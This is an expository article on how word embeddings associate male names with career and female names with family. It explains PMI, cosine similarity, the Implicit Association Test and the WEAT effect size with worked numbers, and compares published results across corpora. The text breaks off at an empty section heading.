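# How word embeddings associate men with career and women with family, and what this reveals

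## Word embeddings and the psychological test behind the comparison

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector. A computer program calculates these vectors from a corpus, a large body of text such as Wikipedia, by tracking which words appear near each other. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. In many English embeddings, compared with female names such as Amy and Lisa, male names such as John and Paul are closer to career words such as *salary* and *office* relative to family words such as *wedding* and *children*. This pattern, called the career–family association, resembles a familiar gender stereotype, a widely shared link between a gender and a role that may or may not be accurate on average.

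Much of the interest in this pattern comes from a comparison with people. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, took the names and words used in the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychological experiment, and looked them up in an embedding built from web pages. They found the same association that appears in people's reaction times on the test. Interpreting this match requires knowing what makes two word vectors close and what the reaction times measure.

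### Learning vectors from neighbouring words

Linguists in the 1950s noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the idea with *ongchoi*, a loanword from Cantonese. A reader who doesn't know the word but keeps seeing it near *garlic*, *rice* and *leaves* can guess that it names a leafy green, because *spinach* and *chard* appear near the same words.

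The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to count how often each word appears near every other word, perhaps within four words on either side. A word's counts form a vector. In one set of Wikipedia counts, *cherry* appears near *pie* 442 times and near *computer* twice, while *information* appears near *pie* 5 times and near *computer* 3,325 times.

Raw tallies have an obvious weakness, which is that common words pile up high counts with almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. An earlier draft of the same textbook chapter, *Vector Semantics and Embeddings*, gives the formula for a word w and a neighbour c:

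PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

An invented corpus contains 10,000 word pairs. *She* occurs in 100 of them, *wedding* in 50, and the two together in 4. If the words were unrelated, we would expect them to occur together in 100 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.5 pairs. The observed count is 8 times that, so the PMI is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. *He* occurs in 200 pairs, 2 of them with *wedding*. The expected count is 200 × 50 / 10,000 = 1, so the PMI is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. *Wedding* occurs with *she* twice as often as with *he*, even though *he* is twice as common in this corpus. The ratio of observed to expected count is therefore four times as high for *she* as for *he*, which corresponds to the 2-bit difference in PMI.

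PMI is calculated from how often words occur together, regardless of what the sentence asserts, so "she refused the wedding" adds as much to the count for *she* and *wedding* as "she planned the wedding". It also tends to give rare words high scores. If an unusual name occurred in only one of the 10,000 pairs, and that pair contained *wedding*, the number of joint occurrences expected by chance would be 0.005 and the PMI would be about 7.6 bits, based on a single sentence. Researchers can reduce this effect, for instance by inflating the probability of rare neighbours before dividing, but the scores for rare words still rest on little evidence.

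Count vectors are as long as the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 entries, most of them zero. Static word embeddings represent similar information in 50 to 1,000 numbers, none of which has a clear interpretation by itself. *Static* means that each word has one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. The name Bill and a bill in the post therefore share a vector, unless capitalised and lowercase forms are stored separately.

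Three methods for making such tables come up repeatedly in work on the career–family association:

- word2vec trains a classifier to tell a word's real neighbours from randomly drawn words, and then keeps the classifier's weights as the word vectors.
- GloVe, short for Global Vectors, starts from co-occurrence counts over the whole corpus and uses ratios of the resulting probabilities.
- fastText extends word2vec by learning vectors for fragments of words as well, so that it can assemble a vector for a word the corpus never contained.

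The word2vec procedure is worth following for one step. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Lisa planned the wedding with her parents" and the window is two words on each side. For the target *wedding*, the real neighbours are *planned*, *the*, *with* and *her*. The program pairs *wedding* with each of these, and for every real pair it also makes up a few false ones with words drawn at random, say *wedding* and *coaxial*. It starts with random vectors. For a target vector w and a neighbour vector c it multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, which gives the dot product c · w, and it converts that into a probability that the pair is real:

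P(real | w, c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

The program shifts both vectors slightly, raising the probability if the pair is real and lowering it if the pair is false. It repeats this over millions of sentences. No one labels any word as masculine, domestic or professional.

The results are related to those of counting, although the method looks very different. Jurafsky and Martin point to a proof that word2vec implicitly optimises a function of a count matrix with PMI weights, so the bits in the wedding example are close to what the method works with. The compression also helps. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues mention pilot experiments with human free associations in which raw co-occurrence probabilities gave substantially weaker results than embeddings.

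### Cosine similarity and shared neighbours

To say how close two words are, researchers usually measure the angle between their vectors. Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle, and for two vectors v and w with n entries it equals:

cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / ( √(v₁² + … + vₙ²) × √(w₁² + … + wₙ²) )

The numerator is the dot product. The denominator divides out the lengths of the vectors, which would otherwise give frequent words higher scores because their counts are higher. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. When the vectors contain only the counts for *pie*, *data* and *computer*, the cosine of *digital* and *information* is 0.996, and that of *cherry* and *information* is 0.018.

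Two words can have a high cosine without ever standing together. Here is a second invented corpus, in which neither Amy nor Greg occurs anywhere near *wedding*:

| | near *bride* | near *guests* | near *salary* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Greg | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| *wedding* | 8 | 6 | 0 |

The dot product of Amy and *wedding* is 3 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 48. The vectors have lengths 5 and 10, so their cosine is 48/50, or 0.96. For Greg and *wedding*, the dot product is 24 and the cosine is 0.48. Amy's cosine with *wedding* is twice Greg's, entirely because of the other words around them.

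Linguists distinguish first-order co-occurrence, where words typically appear near each other (*wrote* and *book*), from second-order co-occurrence, where words have similar neighbours (*wrote* and *said*). Cosines between embedding vectors depend heavily on the second kind. In word2vec, this is because the program keeps two vectors for every word, one as a target and one as a neighbour, and training compares target vectors with neighbour vectors. Users commonly discard the neighbour vectors and compare only the target vectors, which become similar when their words have similar neighbours. Some users instead add each word's two vectors together, so the cosine also reflects first-order co-occurrence.

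This indirectness is part of the attraction for social psychologists. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) argue in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* that people seldom spell out crude stereotypes, and that embeddings can pick up associations that no single sentence states. However, a high cosine is hard to trace. One can list the four pairs containing *she* and *wedding*, but nobody can point to the sentences that put Amy near *wedding*.

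The width of the window also affects what "close" means. With two words on each side, the nearest neighbours of *Hogwarts* in one experiment were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale. With five words on each side, they were *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*. Narrow windows favour words of the same type, and wide windows favour words from the same topic. A name and a career word are different types of word, so their closeness presumably has more to do with topic.

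Durrheim and colleagues note that the average vectors of male and female word sets are close together because words like *he* and *she* play similar roles in sentences and appear in mostly the same contexts. The career–family association is therefore a difference between vectors that are mostly alike. Researchers usually measure it with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares two sets of names by their average cosines with two sets of other words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues modelled the test on the IAT.

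### The gender–career Implicit Association Test

The psychologists Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the IAT in 1998. Participants are timed as they use two keys to sort words as fast as they can, and they are not asked for their opinions. The test's premise is that people perform better when a response draws on a stronger mental link than when it draws on a weaker one (Ratliff and Smith, 2024, *The Implicit Association Test*).

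The gender–career version uses 32 words. Eight are male names (John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff, Bill) and eight are female names (Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann, Donna). The career words are *executive, management, professional, corporation, salary, office, business* and *career*. The family words are *home, parents, children, family, cousins, marriage, wedding* and *relatives*. In the standard layout a participant goes through seven blocks of trials:

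| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | male names | female names |
| 2 | 20 | career words | family words |
| 3 and 4 | 20, then 40 | male names and career words | female names and family words |
| 5 | 20 | female names | male names |
| 6 and 7 | 20, then 40 | female names and career words | male names and family words |

Blocks 1, 2 and 5 are practice. Blocks 3 and 4 are congruent, because the pairs that share a key match the stereotype. For example, the participant presses left for both *salary* and Kevin. Blocks 6 and 7 are incongruent, because *salary* now shares a key with Donna, and *wedding* with Kevin. About half the participants do the incongruent blocks first, since the software randomises the order. The score is the average reaction time in the incongruent blocks minus the average in the congruent ones. Later scoring rules divide this difference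 by a measure of spread to give a *D* score between −2 and 2.

The score thus combines four pairings into one number. A person who links women strongly with family but has no particular view about men and careers could get the same score as someone who links men strongly with careers but has no particular view about women and family. WEAT scores are ambiguous in the same way.

*Harvesting Implicit Group Attitudes and Beliefs From a Demonstration Web Site* (Nosek, Banaji and Greenwald, 2002) reports the large early dataset for this test. Between October 1998 and April 2000, visitors to the site completed some 600,000 tests of various kinds in a simplified online format. Of these, 42,105 were on gender and career, and 38,797 remained after the researchers removed people who responded very slowly or made errors on more than a quarter of the trials in a critical block. People took an average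 of 95 milliseconds longer per response in the incongruent condition, with a standard deviation across people of 133 milliseconds, which gives an effect size of d = 0.72. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly three people in four would fall on the stereotypical side of zero.

Before the test, visitors also rated their belief on a single five-point scale. Their answers showed the same association, with d = 0.50. Women showed a slightly larger effect than men on the timed test (0.76 against 0.66) but a smaller one on the question. The correlation between the two measures was only .17, although error in the timed test probably lowers that figure. Nosek and colleagues interpreted the women's results as a sign that people can absorb an association from their culture without endorsing it. That interpretation is plausible, but a single survey question is a weak measure of what people endorse.

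The visitors were not a representative sample of any population. The site received more than 150,000 visits in the five days after American television programmes, including one about prejudice, drew attention to it in March 2000. Across all the tests, 62% of those who gave their gender were women and 77% of those who gave their ethnicity were White. Visitors could also take a test repeatedly, though restricting the data to people who reported having done no more than one task changed the results little. Such a check cannot show how people who never visited the site would have scored.

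### Disputes about what the scores mean

Critics have two main objections to the IAT. The first is that it doesn't measure individuals reliably. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* cites a study in which people took a race IAT twice, two months apart. Their two scores correlated at only .44, whereas self-reported racial preference correlated at .88. The standard error of one person's score is SD × √(1 − r), where r is the retest correlation. At .44, the 95% interval extends about one and a half standard deviations either side of the score.

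Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, estimated the uncertainty more directly by repeatedly resampling each person's trials from a large online dataset and recalculating the score each time. On the race test, a *D* score of 0, which the Project Implicit website long reported to visitors as no bias, was compatible with anything from −0.38 to 0.38. A score of 0.35, the old threshold for "moderate" bias, was compatible with anything from 0.02 to 0.68. The IAT was still the most precise overall of the six implicit measures they compared. Their data cover race, politics and self-esteem, so the exact intervals may differ for gender and career, but the format is the same and there is no obvious reason to expect much better precision.

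The cause of the instability is unsettled. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, used statistical models to separate the processes behind race IAT responses in six datasets, with 2,036 people tested twice. The component representing associations had poor stability over time. They concluded that associations either change with context or are stable but hard to measure, and they could not tell which from their data.

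A test of this kind would matter more if it predicted what people do, beyond what they are willing to report, but researchers still disagree about whether it does. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* examined 250 outcomes in ten domains and found that the answer "varied drastically depending on the measure used". A variant that times responses to one group at a time predicted outcomes at nearly twice the rate of the next best measure, and no two measures agreed in more than 75% of the analyses. Another recent article reported that implicit attitudes correlate reliably with socially important behaviour. A critical blog post, Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), objected that the article's data gave no strong evidence that implicit and explicit measures capture different things, once one allows for the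 effects of the measuring method.

Defenders reply that the test works better for groups than for individuals. Ratliff and Smith concede that the same person's score is likely to differ from one occasion to the next, while group-level preferences remain large. (Both have ties to Project Implicit, the nonprofit that runs the test website. Ratliff once directed it, and Smith sits on its scientific advisory board.) In the two-month race study, the group average barely moved even though individuals' rankings changed. This is partly because random errors cancel when one averages over many people. With 38,797 gender–career scores and a standard deviation of 133 milliseconds, the standard error of the mean is about 0.7 milliseconds, which is tiny compared with the 95-millisecond average. The true margin of error is slightly wider because some people took the test more than once. Averaging doesn't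 correct for who chose to visit the site, or for any feature of the task that shifts everybody's score in the same direction.

Ratliff and Smith describe a "bias of crowds" model, in which a person's score reflects what comes to mind easily in a given setting, and the group average reflects the surroundings that people share. In support, they cite studies in which the average race IAT scores of American counties track disparities in school discipline and police stops. Other psychologists maintain that the test captures a real individual trait with a lot of noise. Both accounts predict unstable individual scores and a stable average, so the stable average does not favour either. The difference matters for the comparison with text because, if scores mostly reflect shared surroundings, which include books, news and web pages, the reaction times and the word vectors may partly measure the same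 thing.

The IAT's poor precision for individuals matters relatively little here, because researchers compare embeddings with group averages. The group may be one website's visitors or, as in Lewis and Lupyan (2020), 657,335 people across 39 countries. Both tests use an effect size called d, but the two are not directly comparable. In the IAT, d is the average score divided by the spread among people. An embedding combines the writing of everyone who contributed to the corpus, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues stress that it offers no way to observe how those writers differ. The spread in the WEAT is instead among words, in this case sixteen first names. A d above 0.72 from an embedding would therefore not show that the text is more stereotyped than the people who took the IAT.

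## How the association test turns word vectors into an effect size

The career–family WEAT starts with 256 cosines, one for each pairing of sixteen names with sixteen career and family words, and reduces them to a single number, the effect size d. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), the published version of the 2016 paper, sets out the arithmetic. Researchers still use the test widely, and *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) lists later versions for sentences, images, speech and video. The last step in calculating d is a division that removes the absolute size of the gap between male and female names.

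### One score per name

The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Caliskan and colleagues took all four sets unchanged from the gender–career IAT. X is its eight male names, Y its eight female names, A its eight career words and B its eight family words.

The score of one name w is its average cosine with the career words minus its average cosine with the family words:

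s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

Suppose each vocabulary had only two words, and Kevin had a cosine of 0.30 with *salary*, 0.22 with *office*, 0.14 with *wedding* and 0.26 with *children*. His career average would be 0.26, his family average 0.20 and his score 0.06. A positive score means only that the name is closer to the career words than to the family words. Averages of 0.02 and −0.04 would also give 0.06, although the name would be close to neither set.

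Most words have several meanings, so a single cosine is a noisy measure of how two concepts are related. Caliskan and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging over small sets of words. As they acknowledge, cosines between word vectors also have no intuitive interpretation, so a value of 0.06 can't be called large or small on its own.

### The raw difference and the effect size

Say that the same steps give Greg a score of 0.02, Amy −0.04 and Lisa −0.08. The male names average 0.04 and the female names −0.06, so the raw difference is 0.10. The effect size divides this by the standard deviation of all the names' scores:

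d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

The four scores average −0.01, and their distances from that average are 0.07, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.07. The mean of the squared distances is 0.0029, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.054. Dividing 0.10 by the unrounded value gives d ≈ 1.86.

Dividing every score by ten gives the male names 0.006 and 0.002, and the female names −0.004 and −0.008. The raw difference falls to 0.01 and the standard deviation to 0.0054. Because both shrink by the same factor, d is still 1.86. Much larger scores can also give a similar d. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) illustrates the formula with invented scores of 0.5 for *he*, 0.3 for *man*, −0.3 for *she* and −0.6 for *woman*. Their raw difference is 0.85, 85 times as large as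 in the shrunken example, but d is about 1.9.

A large d therefore means that the two groups of names separate cleanly, though the gap between them may be small. A wider gap can even come with a smaller d. If both male names scored 0.05 and both female names 0.04, d would be exactly 2. If the male names scored 0.30 and 0.10 and the female names −0.10 and −0.30, the gap would be forty times as large, but d would be only 1.79, because the scores within each group vary more.

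Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, observed something similar in real vectors. They scored stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a language model. The two groups were more distinct in a smaller selection of titles than in a larger one, yet the smaller selection had a lower d. They conclude that the WEAT is useful for confirming that a bias exists but not for measuring its size.

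Dividing is still useful because raw differences are hard to compare between embeddings, whereas d has the same range in all of them. Schröder and colleagues show that the highest score a word can reach depends on how far apart the two attribute sets lie in the embedding. If career and family words had very similar vectors in one embedding and very different ones in another, every name would tend to score closer to zero in the first, whatever its gender. But if a paper reports only d, readers can't recover the raw difference from it. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023), d is the test output that researchers use most.

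### Why d cannot exceed 2

Suppose all the male names have one score, all the female names have another, and the two scores are a distance D apart. With equal numbers of each, the overall average lies halfway between them. Every score is then D/2 from the average, which makes the standard deviation D/2, and D divided by D/2 is 2. Any variation among the male names or among the female names raises the standard deviation without changing D, so d drops below 2. If W is the typical spread within the groups (the square root of their average variance), the relation is:

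d = D / √(W² + D²/4)

Schröder and colleagues give a formal proof for two groups of any equal size. The ceiling squeezes the top of the scale:

| Raw difference divided by within-group spread (D/W) | d |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 1.94 |

The separation between the groups doubles from the third row to the fourth, but d rises by only 0.15. Two embeddings with effect sizes of 1.8 and 1.9 may therefore differ considerably in the separation between the groups.

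The maximum d depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. Statisticians often use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of the squared distances from the mean by one less than the number of observations. In the four-name example, this raises the standard deviation to 0.062 and lowers d from 1.86 to 1.61. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, report that Caliskan and colleagues used an unbiased estimate of this kind. For sixteen names, it makes the maximum 2 × √(15/16), or about 1.94, rather than the 2.0 that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues mention in a footnote. Two programs that use different formulas can therefore produce values of d that differ by about 3% for the same sixteen names and the same vectors.

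Papers often treat d as a version of Cohen's d, a standard effect size in psychology, and Ono and colleagues repeat its usual thresholds of 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. But psychologists usually calculate Cohen's d by dividing the gap between two groups by the spread within them, while the WEAT divides by the spread across all the names, which includes the gap itself. The two formulas give nearly the same result for small effects but very different results for large ones. In the web embedding that Caliskan and colleagues used, the career–family d was 1.81, and the usual formula would give a value between 4 and 5, depending on the type of standard deviation.

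### What the permutation test can establish

Any two groups of eight names will differ a little in their average scores. To check whether a gap is larger than such accidents would produce, the WEAT uses a permutation test. It pools the sixteen names, divides them into two groups of eight in other ways, and recalculates the gap for each division. The statistic is the sum of the scores in one group minus the sum in the other, which is eight times the raw difference:

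S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s over X − sum of s over Y

The p-value is the proportion of divisions (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) that give a larger statistic than the true one:

p = Pr[ S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B) ]

There are only six ways to split four names into a first pair and a second pair. With the scores from the worked example, the six statistics are 0.20, 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.20. Only the true division, with Kevin and Greg as the first pair and Amy and Lisa as the second, reaches 0.20. If we count that division itself, one of the six scores at least 0.20, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17. Despite its d of 1.86, the example is far from statistically significant, and no other scores for four names could give a lower p.

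Sixteen names can be split into a first and second group of eight in 16! / (8! × 8!) = 12,870 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/12,870, or about 0.00008. (The strict "greater than" in the formula leaves out the true division and would give p = 0 when no other division scores higher. May and colleagues include it, which is more cautious.) Every embedding in which the lowest-scoring male name scores higher than the highest-scoring female name gets the minimum p-value, however wide or small the gap between them.

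May and colleagues explain that Caliskan's team drew 100,000 random divisions instead of going through all 12,870, then fitted a bell curve to the results and calculated p from its tail. Calculated this way, p depends almost entirely on d and the number of names, so the small p-value is not separate evidence from the large d. For sixteen names, random divisions give effect sizes centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. An effect size of 1.81 is 3.62 standard deviations from the centre, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00015. Caliskan's team rounded this up to 10⁻³ in the published table.

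Cohen's labels fit the test poorly. By the same calculation, about a third of random divisions of sixteen names produce a "medium" effect of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, and about one in nine produces a "large" effect of at least 0.8.

Caliskan and colleagues describe the permutation test in prose as randomly permuting the attribute words, but their formula reshuffles the target words, here the names. The corpus, the embedding, and the career and family words stay fixed. A small p-value therefore means that the scores of these sixteen names line up with gender better than with almost any other way of dividing them. It doesn't show that other career words or text by other writers would give the same result. It also doesn't measure the proportion of people who hold a stereotype, because the test doesn't sample people. Applying the result to other names takes some judgement too,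 because these sixteen are not a random sample of names.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object that the test creates "false confidence" by treating averages as raw data. Each name's score summarizes sixteen cosines, and the test does not account for how much those cosines vary. They generated random cosines for two groups of words that, by design, did not differ, and picked out one sample with a d of 1.27 and a low p-value. In the individual cosines, the difference between the groups looked modest. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.005 to 0.061 for one set of attribute words and from −0.03 to 0.009 for the other.

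The example is weaker than it looks because they chose it for being unusual. With eight names on each side, chance produces an effect size that far from zero in only about one sample in a hundred, and one as large as 1.81 far less often. Their broader point still holds. Kevin's score would still be 0.06 if one career word accounted for all of it, and a slightly different word list might then make it disappear.

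Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, test the other side of the comparison by keeping the name vectors fixed and applying 10,000 random rotations to all the other word vectors together. Each rotation preserves the relations among these words but breaks any link between them and the names. A low p-value then means that the names and vocabulary line up better than they would by chance, not that the labels "male" and "female" divide the names well.

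### Why the effect sizes for text and people are not comparable

Caliskan and colleagues print their d of 1.81 in the same table row as the 0.72 from the online IAT. These numbers don't show that web text is two and a half times as stereotyped as the people who took the test. The researchers warn against this comparison in the caption and write in the supplement that the meaning of the numbers is "entirely different" in the two cases.

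The two effect sizes are hard to compare because the IAT's d depends on the spread among people and the WEAT's on the spread among names. If visitors to the IAT website had varied half as much around the same average delay, their d would have doubled to more than 1.4, although the average visitor's association would have been no stronger. Similarly, adding a few unisex names to the WEAT's sixteen would probably lower its d, even if the text stayed the same. The scales also differ, because the WEAT's d cannot exceed 2 and the IAT's has no such limit.

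A fairer comparison would need a separate embedding for each of many writers. One could then divide the average raw difference by the spread among writers, as researchers do with IAT participants. This is hard because few people have written enough to train a reliable embedding. Even with such embeddings, the raw differences would be in cosines for the embeddings and milliseconds for the IAT, with no way to convert between them. One can still compare the direction of the association, which is the same in both tests.

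### Men and career, or women and family

The raw difference combines four average cosines, and very different sets of four can produce the same total. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, break the test down into its parts. For a GloVe embedding with an overall career–family d of 1.81, they found these averages (the differences are simple subtraction):

| | Career words | Family words | Career minus family |
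|---|---|---|---|
| Male names | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Female names | 0.09 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Male minus female | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.16 |

When each group of names is considered separately, the association seems to come almost entirely from the female names. Male names are about equally close to career and family words, while female names are much closer to family words. Wolfe and colleagues calculate an effect size for each group and get 0.31 for the male names, which is not statistically significant, and −1.39 for the female names.

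Down the columns, the picture changes. Career words are closer to male names by 0.09, and family words are closer to female names by 0.07. The two vocabularies contribute about equally, with careers slightly ahead. This is the comparison that a single-category test makes, by measuring one vocabulary at a time. For a single word such as *wedding*, the formula is:

s(w, Y, X) = (mean of cos(w, y) over Y − mean of cos(w, x) over X) / (standard deviation of cos(w, n) over all sixteen names n)

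Researchers can repeat this for each family word without using any career words. Caliskan and colleagues used the same formula to score occupations, replacing the names with general gender words such as *woman* and *he*.

Both readings of the table are arithmetically correct, and they differ because they use different baselines. Reading along the rows assumes that names in general would be equally close to career and family words if gender played no part. In this embedding, however, the sixteen names are closer on average to family words (cosine 0.195) than to career words (0.135), perhaps because people use first names more when writing about relatives than about corporations. Relative to that baseline, male names lean towards career by 0.08 and female names lean towards family by the same amount. Reading down the columns assumes that male and female names are equally close to words in general.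 That is nearly true here (averages of 0.17 and 0.16), so the column reading needs less correction. It gives little support to the idea that the association is only about women.

Swinger and colleagues prove that a WEAT score for two groups breaks down into four associations, each between one group and one vocabulary. A high score can therefore come from male names being close to career words, female names being close to family words, male names being far from family words, female names being far from career words, or any mixture of these, and the combined score alone doesn't identify which.

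### Projecting words onto a he–she axis

The raw difference also has a geometric form. Swinger and colleagues write the WEAT statistic as a dot product of two differences. For the raw difference, with every word vector scaled to length 1, this becomes:

raw difference = (average male name − average female name) · (average career word − average family word)

The raw difference in the table above is 0.16 whether we score names by how far they lean towards career or score career and family words by how far they lean towards male names. Scoring the words does change the effect size, because we then divide by the standard deviation of the words' scores instead of the names' scores.

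Some researchers drop the sets of names and measure each word against a single gender axis. In a two-dimensional example, suppose *he* is (0.28, 0.96) and *she* is (−0.28, 0.96). The two vectors are very similar, with a cosine of 0.84. Subtracting *she* from *he* cancels what they share and leaves (0.56, 0), an axis that runs from female on the left to male on the right. If *wedding* is (−0.6, 0.8), its position on the axis is −0.6, well towards the female end. Its cosine is 0.60 with *he* and 0.936 with *she*, and the difference, −0.336, equals its position on the axis, −0.6, times the axis's length, 0.56.

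An axis based on a single pair of words is unreliable, so researchers often take the differences between the vectors in several pairs, such as *he* and *she* or *boy* and *girl*, and calculate the main direction those differences share. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, recommend this kind of measure over the WEAT, which they argue overestimates associations. They take the dot product of a word's vector with the axis, without dividing by the length of the word's vector. An advantage of any such axis is that researchers can score a single word, such as *wedding*, without a contrasting set of career words.

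The method has weaknesses too. Schröder and colleagues tried 25 gendered pairs in the language model BERT and found that the main direction mostly reflected two of them. A word in the middle of the axis may also still have gendered associations. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak relay the objection that *math* and *delicate* could be equally close to *he* and *she* while *math* lies near *scientific* and *delicate* near *caring*. A projection onto the axis would treat both words as neutral, although their neighbours are stereotypically associated with opposite genders.

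## Effect sizes measured in English text

The best-known career–family effect sizes come from Caliskan and colleagues, who tested two large embeddings with the sixteen names from the IAT. The effect size, d, was 1.81 in GloVe vectors from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages with 840 billion tokens (roughly, words), and 1.89 in word2vec vectors from about 100 billion tokens of Google News. Of the ten association tests the team ran on each embedding, the career–family test gave the largest effect, exceeding even uncontroversial associations such as flowers with pleasant words (1.50 and 1.54).

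Caliskan and colleagues explain that results are harder to replicate in the news corpus because it is smaller and uncommon names occur in it less often. In one test, European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words, but the effect fell from 1.41 in the web vectors to 0.58 in the news vectors. A similar difference between young and old people's names disappeared. John, Lisa and the other career–family names are common, which probably helps explain why their result replicated.

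Other researchers have since run the test on smaller and more varied texts, usually with words such as *he* and *mother* in place of the names. *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language* (Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues, 2021) covers seven collections of speech, books and screen scripts, with a separate embedding trained on each. *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains* (Chaloner and Maldonado, 2019) compares news, tweets, biomedical articles and a sample of Wikipedia. *Gender Representation and Bias in Indian Civil Service Mock Interviews* (Banerjee, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) uses transcripts of practice interviews. In the table, p is the p-value from a permutation test and SE is the standard error.

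| Text | Algorithm | Target words | d | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, 840 billion tokens | GloVe | 16 names | 1.81 | p ≤ 0.001 | Caliskan and colleagues |
| Google News, 100 billion tokens | word2vec | 16 names | 1.89 | p ≤ 0.0001 | Caliskan and colleagues |
| Google News, same vectors | word2vec | 16 career and family words | 1.37 | p = 0.001 | Chaloner and Maldonado |
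| Twitter, 400 million posts | word2vec | 16 career and family words | 1.31 | p = 0.003 | Chaloner and Maldonado |
| Wikipedia sample with balanced pronouns | fastText | 14 career and family words | 1.44 | p = 0.002 | Chaloner and Maldonado |
| Biomedical articles, 30-word window | word2vec | 16 career and family words | 0.67 | p = 0.10 | Chaloner and Maldonado |
| Biomedical articles, 2-word window | word2vec | 16 career and family words | −0.42 | p = 0.79 | Chaloner and Maldonado |
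| Adult books, 40.3 million words | fastText | 26 gender terms | 1.09 | SE 0.42 | Charlesworth and colleagues |
| Adult telephone speech, 3.1 million | fastText | 26 gender terms | 1.07 | SE 0.43 | Charlesworth and colleagues |
| Children's books, 4.6 million | fastText | 26 gender terms | 1.05 | SE 0.45 | Charlesworth and colleagues |
| Children's films and television, 6.7 million | fastText | 26 gender terms | 0.97 | SE 0.38 | Charlesworth and colleagues |
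| Adult films and television, 2.1 million | fastText | 26 gender terms | 0.69 | SE 0.40 | Charlesworth and colleagues |
| Children speaking to parents, 2.6 million | fastText | 26 gender terms | 0.69 | SE 0.39 | Charlesworth and colleagues |
| Parents speaking to children, 5.8 million | fastText | 26 gender terms | −0.13 | SE 0.40 | Charlesworth and colleagues |
| All seven collections pooled | fastText | 26 gender terms | 0.76 | SE 0.16 | Charlesworth and colleagues |
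| Indian practice interviews, 4.5 million tokens | fastText | 16 career and family words | 0.29 | ± 0.07 over five runs | Banerjee and colleagues |

Thirteen of the fifteen individual scores are positive, but they range from −0.42 to 1.89. Some of that range comes from the texts, and much of it from the choice of words and from chance.

### Speech, books and screen media

Charlesworth and colleagues wanted to know whether young children hear and express the same associations as adults. They used transcripts of 6,518 conversations between children and their parents or other carers, most recorded between 1970 and 1990. The children averaged just under three years old. The team split the transcripts into one corpus of children's speech and another of parents' speech. The other five collections are 98 children's books from 1820 to 1922, 1,000 randomly chosen books for adults (most published before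 1923), American telephone calls from 1990 and 1991, and scripts of films and television programmes for children and for adults. Together they contain just over 65 million words, about 60% of them from the adult books.

The researchers chose words that occur in small children's speech, which excluded *executive* and *corporation*. The work words are *work, office, job, business, trade, activity, act* and *money*, and the home words are *baby, house, home, wedding, kid, family* and *marry*. Instead of names, they used thirteen terms for each gender, mostly pronouns and family terms such as *she*, *mommy* and *grandma* or *he*, *daddy* and *grandpa*. They also reduced every word to its root form, such as *ran* to *run*, so that each vector would be based on more occurrences.

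The pooled effect size is 0.76, with a 95% interval from about 0.45 to 1.07. This was the largest pooled effect among the four gender associations tested, though the differences among the four were not significant. Results were generally similar with vectors retrained using GloVe and with vectors from more than 600 billion words of Common Crawl. A longer list of gender words did not change the main conclusions.

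In single-category tests, home words were closer to female terms and work words were closer to male terms, by roughly equal amounts. This agrees with the vocabulary comparison in the GloVe embedding that Wolfe and colleagues analyzed. The pattern can't have held in the parents' speech, though Charlesworth and colleagues write that it "always" held. The combined score for that speech was negative, which could not have happened if both associations had been stereotypical.

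### What a standard error of 0.4 allows

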